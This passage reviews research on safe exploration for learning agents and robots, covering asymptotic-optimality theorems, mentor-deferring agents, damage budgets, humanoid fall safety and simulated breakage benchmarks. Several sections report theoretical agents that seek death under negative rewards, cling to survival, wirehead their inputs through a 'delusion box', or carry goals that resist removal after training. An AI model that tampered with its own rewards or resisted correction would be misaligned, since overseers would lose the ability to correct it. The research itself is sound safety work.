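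The first agents kept a table of positions and learned how each action moved them. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and slid into the lava. It continued to treat the ice as informative, although a perfect learner would find nothing left to learn from pure chance, as with the random button. The agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started and never died.

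Adding the two rewards worked better than using either alone. The agent with both rewards explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control its movements there, so it made more discoveries per death than the agent seeking only information. The combined reward was higher in places where the agent had something to learn and could also control the outcome. Nobody had to specify that lava was dangerous or choose a damage weight, although adding the rewards one for one is itself a choice of weight.

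The benefit was smaller in agents that had to learn a model of the world from images. With empowerment alone, such an agent explored the whole starting room but never got through the gap. Mantiuk and colleagues then trained these agents in four simpler kinds of world, each harmful or harmless and predictable or random, and tested them on tasks in new layouts. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable worlds, and empowerment worked best in random ones. Combining information gain with empowerment generally did at least as well as using either alone. In a harmless world where walls moved at random, the information-seeking agent fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal.

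Control is still an imperfect proxy for safety. A robot with reliable wheels at the top of a staircase has complete control over its next move, because driving off the edge is as predictable as turning round. It will hold back only if it can predict how little it could do after the fall. These agents learned to make that kind of prediction about lava by dying in it and starting again.

### Conflicting goals as a safeguard

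Muraven (2017) argues in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* that designers should want conflict between drives, which the systems above treat as a problem to solve. People pursue many independent goals that often clash, and Muraven thinks this keeps them from following any one goal to a destructive extreme. Muraven therefore proposes giving an artificial agent several competing goals, with one controlling its behavior at a time and the rest suppressed.

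The agent would change goals when it had met the current one, when progress was too slow, or when something in its surroundings made another goal more pressing. Muraven proposes that the suppression of competing goals should weaken with time, so that the agent becomes more likely to switch the longer it has pursued one goal, even if that is going well. An agent like this would eventually leave the random button. With many goals, a mistake in specifying one of them should also do less harm.

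Muraven presents no experiment, but *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests part of the idea. The simulated agent had to keep four internal levels at a set point of 5 by visiting four resources on a grid. One version learned from a single reward that combined all four needs. The other had a separate learner for each need and took the action with the highest total value across the four. Both had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

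The agent with one reward needed a long initial period of random actions to do well, while the agent with four learners did as well or better with almost none. The researchers suggest that the others lead each learner to new places, so it explores while they pursue their own needs. Conflict between drives may therefore produce some curiosity without a specific reward for it. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, a later paper on the same idea, found that separate learners also helped in various other environments.

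Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, far above its set point, as if a gauge had jammed. The agent with four learners kept its other levels steady, while the agent with one reward let them drift and did not clearly recover. This supports Muraven's claim that a fault in one goal does less damage when goals are separate.

But part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers combined the needs. They raised each deviation to the fourth power, added the results and took the square root. With every other need at its target, reducing a shortfall from 2 to 1 earns a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. With another level stuck 15 too high, the same improvement earns only about 0.03. The stuck level nearly eliminated the reward for every other need, and a different formula might have prevented this without separate learners.

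Other systems show that having many goals doesn't always stop a faulty one from taking control. Maggie had several needs as well as fear, but one overcautious estimate still ended all contact with Alvaro because fear outranked the need for company whenever he was near. A single faulty goal does limited harm if the agent adds up its goals and limits the influence of each. If the strongest goal takes control, as in Muraven's design, one that is mistakenly given too much strength can stay in control.

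Fatigue would eventually weaken the robot's fear enough for curiosity to win. Suppose its fear of a corridor has a strength of 4, its curiosity has a strength of 3, and fear loses 5 percent of its strength for every hour that it suppresses curiosity. After six hours fear is down to 2.9 and the robot goes in. This lets the robot correct a mistaken fear, but it also sends the robot into a corridor that really is dangerous, because the passing of time is no evidence about what is inside.

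Fatigue also makes the robot harder to predict. When the robot chooses by a weighted sum, an engineer can predict its actions from its current estimates. Once fatigue, habit and cues from the surroundings affect the choice, the engineer also needs to know what the robot has been doing for the past several hours. The number of cases to check grows quickly with the number of drives. Two drives with ten levels each give 100 combinations, and six give a million, before counting the robot's history or surroundings.

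Muraven concedes much of this. He expects such an agent to be less efficient, easily distracted and prone to giving up. He also thinks each agent may need its own tests, because its goals would depend on its training. He suggests starting with well-known dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, but these would cover very few of the situations in which six drives can conflict. He also allows for some ethical rules that override every other goal, which brings back the hard limit. He notes that a robot with too strict a rule against hurting people might be unable to give an injection.

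Because the goals in his proposal develop together, he expects them to resist change from inside and outside, and he thinks removing one after training would probably cause the whole system to fail. He counts this resistance as a strength, but it is a more serious drawback, because engineers who found a badly specified goal would have to leave it in place or train a new agent from scratch.

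## Why unlimited exploration ends in destruction or incapacity

The rules for weighing danger against novelty leave open how much exploration is enough. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved the danger of one natural answer, which is that an agent should explore until it acts as well as anyone could in its position, whatever kind of world it is in. In a world with lasting hazards, an agent guaranteed to meet this standard will either be destroyed or lose all means of destroying itself, which they call incapacitation.

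### The assumption that every mistake can be undone

Most guarantees about learning agents assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. One common form of this is ergodicity, which means the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Another is that somebody regularly returns the agent to its starting point. The assumption holds for the can collector but not for a robot lying at the bottom of a stairwell with a broken axle.

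Without some assumption of this kind, nobody can guarantee that an agent will earn a high reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

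Asymptotic optimality avoids this difficulty by ignoring past mistakes. It compares the agent with the best that any policy could do from the agent's current position:

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0$$

Here h is everything the agent has done and observed before step t. V^π is the expected discounted reward from step t onward under the agent's policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V* is the highest value any policy could achieve. The strong version of the standard requires the gap between V* and V^π to shrink to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, roughly any world that a computer program could simulate. The weak version requires only that the average gap over the agent's lifetime shrink to zero.

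An earlier paper, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019), points out that an agent can meet the standard by destroying itself on its first step. If its reward is 0 from then on whatever it does, no policy could do better from there. The standard is therefore easy to meet for an agent that has already had an accident. The theorem is about what an agent must do to be sure of meeting the standard.

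### How the proof works

The theorem assumes that, in the real world, the agent's value does not approach its maximum of 1. Under this assumption, called "No Heaven", the agent can't settle into near-perfect rewards forever, though it may still receive a perfect reward from time to time.

Given this, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps meeting a recognisable situation in which some fixed procedure, lasting k steps, would cause the event with a probability above some fixed ε. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible.

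Suppose the inspection robot often passes a steep loading ramp. It has driven down the ramp at full speed three times and gained nothing, and each run has a 1 percent chance of wrecking it. The robot's observations cannot rule out a world that is identical to the real one until the fourth run, after which every reward is the highest possible forever.

In the second world, a fourth run is worth the maximum of 1. A robot that never drives down the ramp again would earn the same there as in the real world, where No Heaven keeps the robot's value below 1. The gap between its value and the maximum would never close, so it would fail the standard in the second world. Because the standard covers every computable world, the robot has to make the fourth run. The same argument applies to worlds where perfect rewards begin after the fifth or sixth run, so the robot must keep making runs without limit.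 Cohen and colleagues call this result the Try Everything Lemma and extend it to procedures of any length by adding one step at a time.

The rest is arithmetic. If every run destroys the robot with a probability of at least ε, the chance of surviving n runs is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which falls to zero as n grows. With independent risks of 1 percent, the robot has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 runs and a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500. The chance of destruction after 500 runs is therefore about 99.3 percent.

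The proof also holds when the risks are unequal or dependent, as long as each run carries a risk of at least ε given everything that happened before. Over infinitely many runs, destruction is certain, but the proof doesn't give a time by which it must happen.

The proof also applies to outcomes other than destruction. For example, if a robot of this kind could always knock someone down a flight of stairs, it would eventually do so.

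For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker result, in which the event happens or becomes inaccessible on a lasting share of the agent's steps. They conclude that the three most interesting agents known to meet either version of the standard all end up destroyed or incapacitated. One is Thompson sampling, which Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) analysed in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent picks one of the worlds it considers possible, favouring the likelier ones, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. To prove that it also loses little reward along the way, Leike and colleagues had to assume that it could recover from its mistakes.

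### What counts as incapacity

A capable agent in the ordinary world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues note that even a pen gives a person the means to do so. They infer that an advanced agent with no way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act. A robot might become incapacitated in this way by jamming its wheels or getting shut in a cupboard. A chess program isn't incapacitated in this sense, because it never could destroy itself.

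The word "incapacitated" also doesn't suit every robot that the definition covers. If a building's owners fenced off every staircase and padded every wall, a robot inside might have no way to destroy itself but still be able to do its job. That outcome is better than the word suggests, but it is hard to arrange anywhere with traffic or open water.

An agent that chooses to stay out of danger is not incapacitated in this sense. The agent that Mantiuk and colleagues rewarded only for control could still reach lava. It survived because it explored too little to meet the standard.

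### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns infinite time, so it doesn't predict how long any particular robot will last. An agent that explores with probability 1/t on step t never stops exploring, but it makes only about 14 exploratory moves in its first million steps. If each of these moves had a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, it would survive the million steps about 87 percent of the time. The expected number of exploratory moves would reach 500 only after about 10²¹⁷ steps.

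No real robot can meet the strong standard in full, either. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. A real agent has to consider fewer worlds. If its designer gives it a finite list of worlds, only finitely many of them can be worlds in which one more run down the ramp leads to perfect rewards. Once the robot has ruled those out, the proof no longer shows that it must try again.

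A designer may also think that asymptotic optimality is too strict a standard. A commenter on Cohen's forum post about the theorem, *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal agent*, observed that the theorem covers universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, a possibility people can safely ignore. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force an agent to give up some knowledge or risk destruction. One of the theorem's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to settle the question, but he never did, and he worried about what he might be missing.

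The main alternative is Bayes optimality, in which an agent starts with a probability for each possible world, updates those probabilities as it learns, and maximises the reward it expects. AIXI, an idealised agent of this kind, considers every computable world and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues give a small example of how this happens. One button always pays 0.5. A second button pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it never pays at all. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second button never pays and 1/4 that it pays from the start. With γ = 0.9, trying the second button once at the start and then returning to the first if it fails is worth

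$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875$$

which is better than the 0.5 from never trying it. But if the agent tries the second button on step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. If the second button starts paying on step 200, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of its life. In a building with hazardous ramps, that might be a price worth paying for survival.

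How much such an agent explores depends on the beliefs it starts with. Leike and colleagues cite a proof that bad enough starting beliefs can make it follow almost any policy that earns some reward. In the forum discussion, the researcher Wei Dai asked why the theorem wasn't simply an argument for Bayes optimality. Cohen answered that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but doesn't necessarily get the balance right, so he still wanted a "parent" to guide it.

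A draft commentary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted in the same discussion, defended a limited kind of exploration. A person trying a new dish doesn't know whether they will like it but is confident it won't poison them. An agent with a good model of the world could similarly explore where it is unsure of the reward but sure that no lasting harm will follow. This seems a sensible aim for most robots, but it doesn't help a robot whose model is wrong about what causes lasting harm, and such errors are most likely in an unfamiliar place.

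### Mentee, an agent that leaves exploring to someone else

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own initiative. It either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets a mentor, who might be a person, choose for it. The probability that it defers to the mentor is

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Bigl\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{m,k}\Bigr\}$$

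V is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. This includes information about both the world and the mentor's habits. The formula includes stretches that began in the past so that Mentee has some chance of completing them. The designer picks η, which sets how readily Mentee defers to the mentor.

With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 4 bits from a single step makes the last factor 0.4. The weight for m = 1 is 1/2, so this term adds 0.2 to the chance of deferring, and the terms for longer stretches raise it further. When Mentee expects to learn nothing, every term is zero, so it acts for itself.

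Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of deferring falls to zero, because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so can gain only a finite amount of information. They also proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. By then it can accurately predict the results of its own policy and the mentor's, so it would change course if its own were worse. The second proof assumes that Mentee doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time.

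The researchers tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 on three-quarters of visits, and others were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 percent of its steps. It outperformed the mentor because it could return to rewarding squares that the mentor reached only by chance. The mentor's perfect knowledge of the traps makes this a favourable test, since a human supervisor in a real building would miss some hazards.

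The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the harm they fear. Its policy must be among those that Mentee considers possible, and the mentor must be available whenever Mentee defers. Cohen and colleagues also considered having the mentor veto dangerous actions instead, which would interfere less with a successful agent. They prefer deferring in complex environments because a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions simply by never thinking of them, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed one.

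Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs, for instance by wrongly concluding that a ramp is safe because it resembles one the mentor used. The guarantee would still hold after the loss, because it compares Mentee with a mentor in the same position. A robot that drove down the stairs in its second week would meet the guarantee if the mentor could do no better from the bottom.

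Later work on asking for help addresses this weakness. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe on every step, calculated by multiplying the chances for each step. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask a mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The agent then asks only in unfamiliar situations. As the time available grows, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

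The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards. It compares the agent with a mentor who sets out from the same starting point, so a fall down the stairs counts against the agent. The average shortfall per step still approaches zero, but it may do so extremely slowly. If a robot describes its situation with n numbers, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as

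$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

To halve the guaranteed average shortfall, the robot needs 16 times as many steps for n = 1 and about 4 million times as many for n = 10. A robot with a camera would need a very compact description of what it sees for this guarantee to be of much use in its lifetime.

### When an agent prefers to die

The theorem concerns agents that are destroyed by accident, whereas Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, asked when an idealised agent such as AIXI would choose to die. They define death as the point after which the agent no longer observes or acts. In some of the worlds AIXI considers, the probabilities of the next observation add up to less than 1, and they interpret the missing part as the chance of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3 percent chance of dying on that step.

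Under this definition, an agent provably treats death exactly like entering a state where every later reward is 0, even if its designer never assigned death a value. An agent that knows its environment and receives only positive rewards will therefore avoid an action that is certain to kill it. If its rewards are all negative, it will take that action whenever it can.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.6 per step for doing its job well and 0.2 per step for doing it badly, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A constant reward that continues forever is then worth ten times its size in total. A second designer subtracts 1 from every reward, which looks like a harmless change of units.

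| Reward scale | Good work | Poor work | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, minus 1 | −4 | −8 | 0 |

Death is the worst option on the first scale but the best on the second, although good work beats poor work by 4 on both. The robot's behaviour changes only because death stays at 0 while the other values shift. If the second designer also gave the robot −1 for every step after its death, death would be worth −10 and the robot would avoid it again.

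*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example where death is possible but not certain. A safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one kills the agent half the time and otherwise gives a reward of 2. If the weight given to rewards halves at each step, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent now does better with the risky action.

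Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way. They warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, because it would need a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. For example, a robot that drives off a loading bay to end its negative rewards could land on someone.

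They also found that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety the longer it survives, whether or not it is safe. Suppose an agent gives equal odds to a harmless world and one with a 1 percent chance of death on every step. After surviving 500 steps, it will be more than 99 percent sure that its world is harmless, even if the true risk is still 1 percent per step. Evidence for the dangerous world could come only from its own death, which it can't learn from. This agent gains false confidence by taking risks and surviving, whereas an excessively fearful robot keeps its mistaken belief because it avoids the danger. The agent can still believe in dangers it has never approached, such as a cliff edge.

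Wyeth and Hutter dispute that the missing probability means death. It could equally reflect ignorance, because some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions. They know of no strong argument that hypotheses tend to stop predicting when the agent has a real chance of dying. If an agent treated the missing part as unknown and planned for the worst, it would expect the lowest possible reward there. Subtracting a constant from every reward would lower that minimum by the same amount, so it would no longer make the agent seek death. The effect of reward sign is better supported where a designer explicitly ends the agent's rewards at death, as the end-of-episode signal does in a video game.

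### Agents built to survive and agents built to know

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an idealised agent whose only aim is to survive. It scores 1 on every step that its program remains unchanged and 0 otherwise. Exploring helps the agent to the extent that it learns about threats, but in some environments the agent stops exploring. Suppose one action erases its program for one step before the environment restores it. Once the agent is confident of this, it never takes the action again. If the action later became harmless, or revealed something important to the agent's survival, the agent would not find out.

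Ring and Orseau also argue that an agent built to earn rewards can turn into a survival agent if it can control its own inputs through what they call a delusion box. The box is much like the reset that let Metoyer's agents clear their needs without doing their task. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.6 without the box will start using it by the time it is about 71 percent sure that the box exists. It can then give itself the maximum reward on every step, and it loses that reward only if something changes its program. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument about a simplified case, not a full proof.

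A knowledge-seeking agent would not be satisfied with the box, because it aims to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and an input it wrote itself gives it no information about the world outside. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced such agents and proved that, for certain planning horizons, they eventually explore as well as possible. Early versions sought improbable observations, so they could fall into the noise trap, as two of them did in *AIXIjs* (2017) when they started beside a source of random signals.

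Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, because it keeps engaging with the real world. They expect the threat of death to make it "more timorous", but it values survival only because it must survive to learn. Suppose it can gain 100 bits of information in safe rooms and another 40 beyond a gap that has a 10 percent chance of destroying it. Crossing first gives an expected total of 0.9 × 140 = 126 bits, while leaving the gap until last gives 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 136. The agent therefore explores the safe rooms first. After that, it can learn nothing more without crossing, so it would accept the 10 percent risk even for a single bit.

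## Damage to the robot, its surroundings and bystanders

A robot that explores or protects itself can damage its own body and nearby objects, and it can injure people. The owner pays for the robot's repairs, but the robot may also break other people's property or injure bystanders, who usually had no say in how it moved. A single measure of safety hides who bears the harm, because a policy can reduce one kind of harm by increasing another. For example, a robot arm that drops a heavy pan to protect its motors may injure someone standing nearby.

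### A falling humanoid

A humanoid robot needs power to balance, unlike a factory arm bolted to the floor, which stays upright when someone cuts its power. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* (2026). In the article, Michele Silva, who works for a safety engineering firm, warns that a humanoid without power could fall over and crush someone. Manufacturers say they know of no serious injuries so far.

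Suppose a humanoid robot, 1.8 metres tall and weighing 80 kilograms, is carrying a crate of glasses when one of its knees stops responding. A worker is standing a metre to its left. A quick step to the left might restore its balance and save both the robot and the glasses, but if the step failed, the robot would land on the worker. Locking every joint would stop its arms and legs fastest, but the rigid robot would then topple like a plank. It could hit anyone within 1.8 metres, and its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second. Folding its legs and dropping straight down is probably safest for the worker, but the knees and hips would take the impact and the glasses would break.

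With its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the robot releases about 700 joules in a full fall, whichever way it goes down. The movement it chooses largely determines what absorbs that energy.

The German company Neura Robotics has chosen the third option for its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, told Mint that the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The Californian company Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics low in the base.

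Even an emergency stop involves a compromise. Digit, a humanoid made by the US company Agility Robotics, has a stop button that leaves the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This is a Category 1 stop, in which the machine slows down under power before losing it, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. It protects the robot and anyone it might fall on, but someone whose hand is caught in a joint would want the motors to release it immediately.

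*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the newest model, Digit 5, avoids people who come near, stops or sits down. It moves aside or stands still for someone at a distance, and may sit if they come very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. The purpose is to protect the person, although the English headline mentions fear, and a fear signal usually protects the robot. If sitting lowered the 80-kilogram robot's centre of mass to 0.4 metres, a fall from there would release less than half as much energy as a fall from standing. But a seated robot is also slow to get out of the way of a forklift.

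### Standards for robots that must balance

No published international safety standard yet deals specifically with industrial robots that need power to stay upright. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing one, ISO 25785-1. The project began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at a US automation trade association, said in the article that the group aims to publish in May 2028. In September 2026 a committee was still reviewing the draft, which ISO's member countries must then vote on.

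The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power. It deals with the significant hazards of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A humanoid in a shop or a home would fall outside it, and ISO refers readers to other standards for those settings, including ISO 13482 for service robots. A second part will cover how companies fit the robots into a particular workplace. ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots, which excludes robots that must balance because they are to have their own standard.

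Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, describes a different kind of standard, an international one that tests walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot that performs well on stairs should fall less often, but its performance doesn't show how a fall would affect a person below it.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards were lagging behind the technology. In the meantime, manufacturers mostly keep people away from the robots. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company's humanoids have worked behind physical barriers wherever their movement or stability poses a risk. The company wants Digit 5 to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people. Standards are voluntary, but Franklin expects customers and regulators to demand certification, which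 would make this standard hard for manufacturers to ignore.

### Giving damage a budget

A designer can also limit damage while a robot is learning. The usual way is to let the agent collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected damage within a budget. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, write this for household robots as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le\hat c$$

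where R is the reward for the task, C is the damage done on each step, and ĉ is the budget. Their C adds up all the damage in the scene, so damage to the robot and damage to objects come out of the same budget.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a jar from behind a wine glass. It can brush past the glass, squeeze its arm against the shelf to avoid the glass, or take the time to clear a path. Ignoring discounting, the three methods give these results per trip:

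| Method | Task reward | Damage to the glass | Damage to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush past | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Squeeze round | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Clear a path | 6 | 1 | 1 |

With a pooled budget of 8, all three methods are acceptable and the robot brushes past the glass. One extra point of reward is enough to shift all the damage from the robot to the glass. If the designer splits the budget, allowing 2 points of damage to objects and 6 to the robot, brushing past exceeds the object limit and squeezing round exceeds the robot limit. On any single trip the robot then has to clear a path, although the total allowance is still 8.

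However, the formula limits only average damage, so it allows some bad trips, as an average limit on risk did for the unexplored corridor. The robot can brush past the glass on a quarter of its trips and squeeze round on the rest. The damage then averages exactly 2 to the glass and 6 to the robot, and the reward averages 9.25. The robot meets both budgets without ever taking the careful route.

If the pooled budget also covered harm to people, the robot could injure someone to save a glass. A separate budget for harm to people prevents this, and the designer can make it very small. With a budget of zero, the robot may be unable to move near anyone, since most movements carry some risk. Other designs rank people's safety above the robot's aims instead of setting a budget for harm.

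Discounting weakens any budget of this kind. With γ = 0.99, damage at step 200 uses about 13 percent as much of the budget as the same damage at the start, so a robot can stay within its limit by delaying the damage.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) points out that a sum also lets safe moments compensate for dangerous ones. Suppose each step of a trip gets a number that is negative when the robot is safe and positive when it has made a fatal mistake. The values −3, −3, 1 and −3 add up to −8, which looks safe although the third step was fatal. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues instead train the agent to predict the largest value it will meet, which here is 1. They first train a safety policy in simulation, and this policy takes over whenever the predicted risk is too high. In tests with a simulated drone and a cart balancing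 a pole, this reduced mistakes to a minimum while still letting the agent reach a wide range of goals.

### OopsieVerse: counting breakages in simulation

To apply a damage budget, a robot needs a measure of damage, which most simulators don't provide. A simulated robot can slam a microwave door and still get full credit for closing it. OopsieVerse gives the robot and every tracked object a health score that starts at 100 and falls as damage accumulates. Each part of an object has its own score, and the object's score is the lowest of these.

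For mechanical damage, the program splits the contact forces on a part into those in line with its change of motion, as in a collision, and those at right angles to it, as in a steady squeeze. The damage on each step is

$$d=\Lambda\,\max\bigl(\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp}-\mathcal{E},\,0\bigr)$$

Here α and β set how sensitive the part is to each kind of force, 𝓔 is the load it can take unharmed, and Λ sets how quickly it takes damage above that load. For an egg with α = 1, β = 2, 𝓔 = 10 and Λ = 0.5, a bump of 8 newtons does no damage because the load is only 8. A squeeze of 8 newtons gives a load of 16, so the egg loses 3 points of health on every step. Similar rules cover heat, cold and spilled liquid, although only one of the two simulators that Balaji and colleagues used can represent these.

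Researchers built 32 tasks, most of which a robot can complete either carefully or by a shortcut that causes damage. The tasks include shelving a cereal box among bottles, pouring water near a laptop and putting wood on a lit fire. They then tested GR00T, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, without training it further. They counted a completion as safe only if nothing was damaged.

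| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |

The gap is widest where the robot succeeds most often, so an ordinary test would miss most of the damage. Every success at moving an object to the microwave was safe, but the average health was only about 29, so the failed attempts must have done all the damage. The safe completion rate doesn't distinguish between a robot that burned its own hand and one that broke the door.

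In training, the researchers used the damage score to subtract a penalty from the task reward. This raised safe completion from 13 to 33 percent for shelving the cereal box and from 20 to 100 percent for moving a cup of water. A robot trained from scratch to put down a plate did so safely more than 80 percent of the time with the penalty and almost never without it. The penalty sums the damage to everything in the scene.

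The researchers also trained robots to imitate people who had steered the simulated robot by hand. On a real arm, they compared a policy trained on recordings made without any damage display with one trained only on recordings in which no health score had dropped below 95. Over 20 attempts each at shelving and pouring, the first policy behaved unsafely 75 percent of the time and completed 70 percent of the tasks, while the second behaved unsafely 15 percent of the time and completed 75 percent. The difference in unsafe behaviour is large even for 20 attempts. In simulation, where the robot had to touch something, the filtered policy more often pushed the cereal box towards a paper bag, which could take the contact, than towards the bottles.

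OopsieVerse has no health score for people, so a robot arm that swings wide to avoid a wine glass would not be penalized for hitting a nearby person.

### Limiting where a learner can go

A damage score is most useful in simulation, where breakages do no real damage. A robot learning in the real world needs to avoid most breakages from the start. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) does this for walking robots by adding a recovery controller that has already learned to stand upright. The designer sets limits on how far the robot's height and tilt may differ from an upright pose. Within these limits, the robot acts on its own policy. As soon as it exceeds them, the recovery controller takes over until the robot is steady again. The limits widen during training, so the robot has more freedom as it improves.

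A standard learner would update its policy as though it had chosen the recovery controller's actions itself, which would distort what it learns. SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the policy update but still uses their consequences to estimate value. It also trains the robot to imitate recoveries, but only successful ones.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared it with PPO, a widely used learning method, on three simulated robots: a two-dimensional, two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a four-legged robot called Ant, and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Fall counts are averages over ten training runs. The last column also includes falls during the recovery controller's training.

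| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairer comparison for someone starting from scratch, though the same recovery controller can be reused for many training runs. The researchers did not test SafeExplorer on hardware, and 830 falls would be far too many for most real robots. The method also depends on the quality of the recovery controller. With another simulated walker, training with poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone.

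The same experiments included two methods that set a limit on falls instead of using a recovery controller. Both stayed within the limit on HalfCheetah but exceeded it on the harder robots. On the Go1, one of them averaged 0.96 falls per episode against a limit of 0.05, and fell more often in total than PPO, which had no limit. Writing a limit into the objective therefore doesn't ensure that a learner will meet it. Daneshmand and colleagues prefer to make falls as rare as possible, rather than allow the agent some falls in exchange for reward. But they count every fall equally, even if the robot lands on a person.

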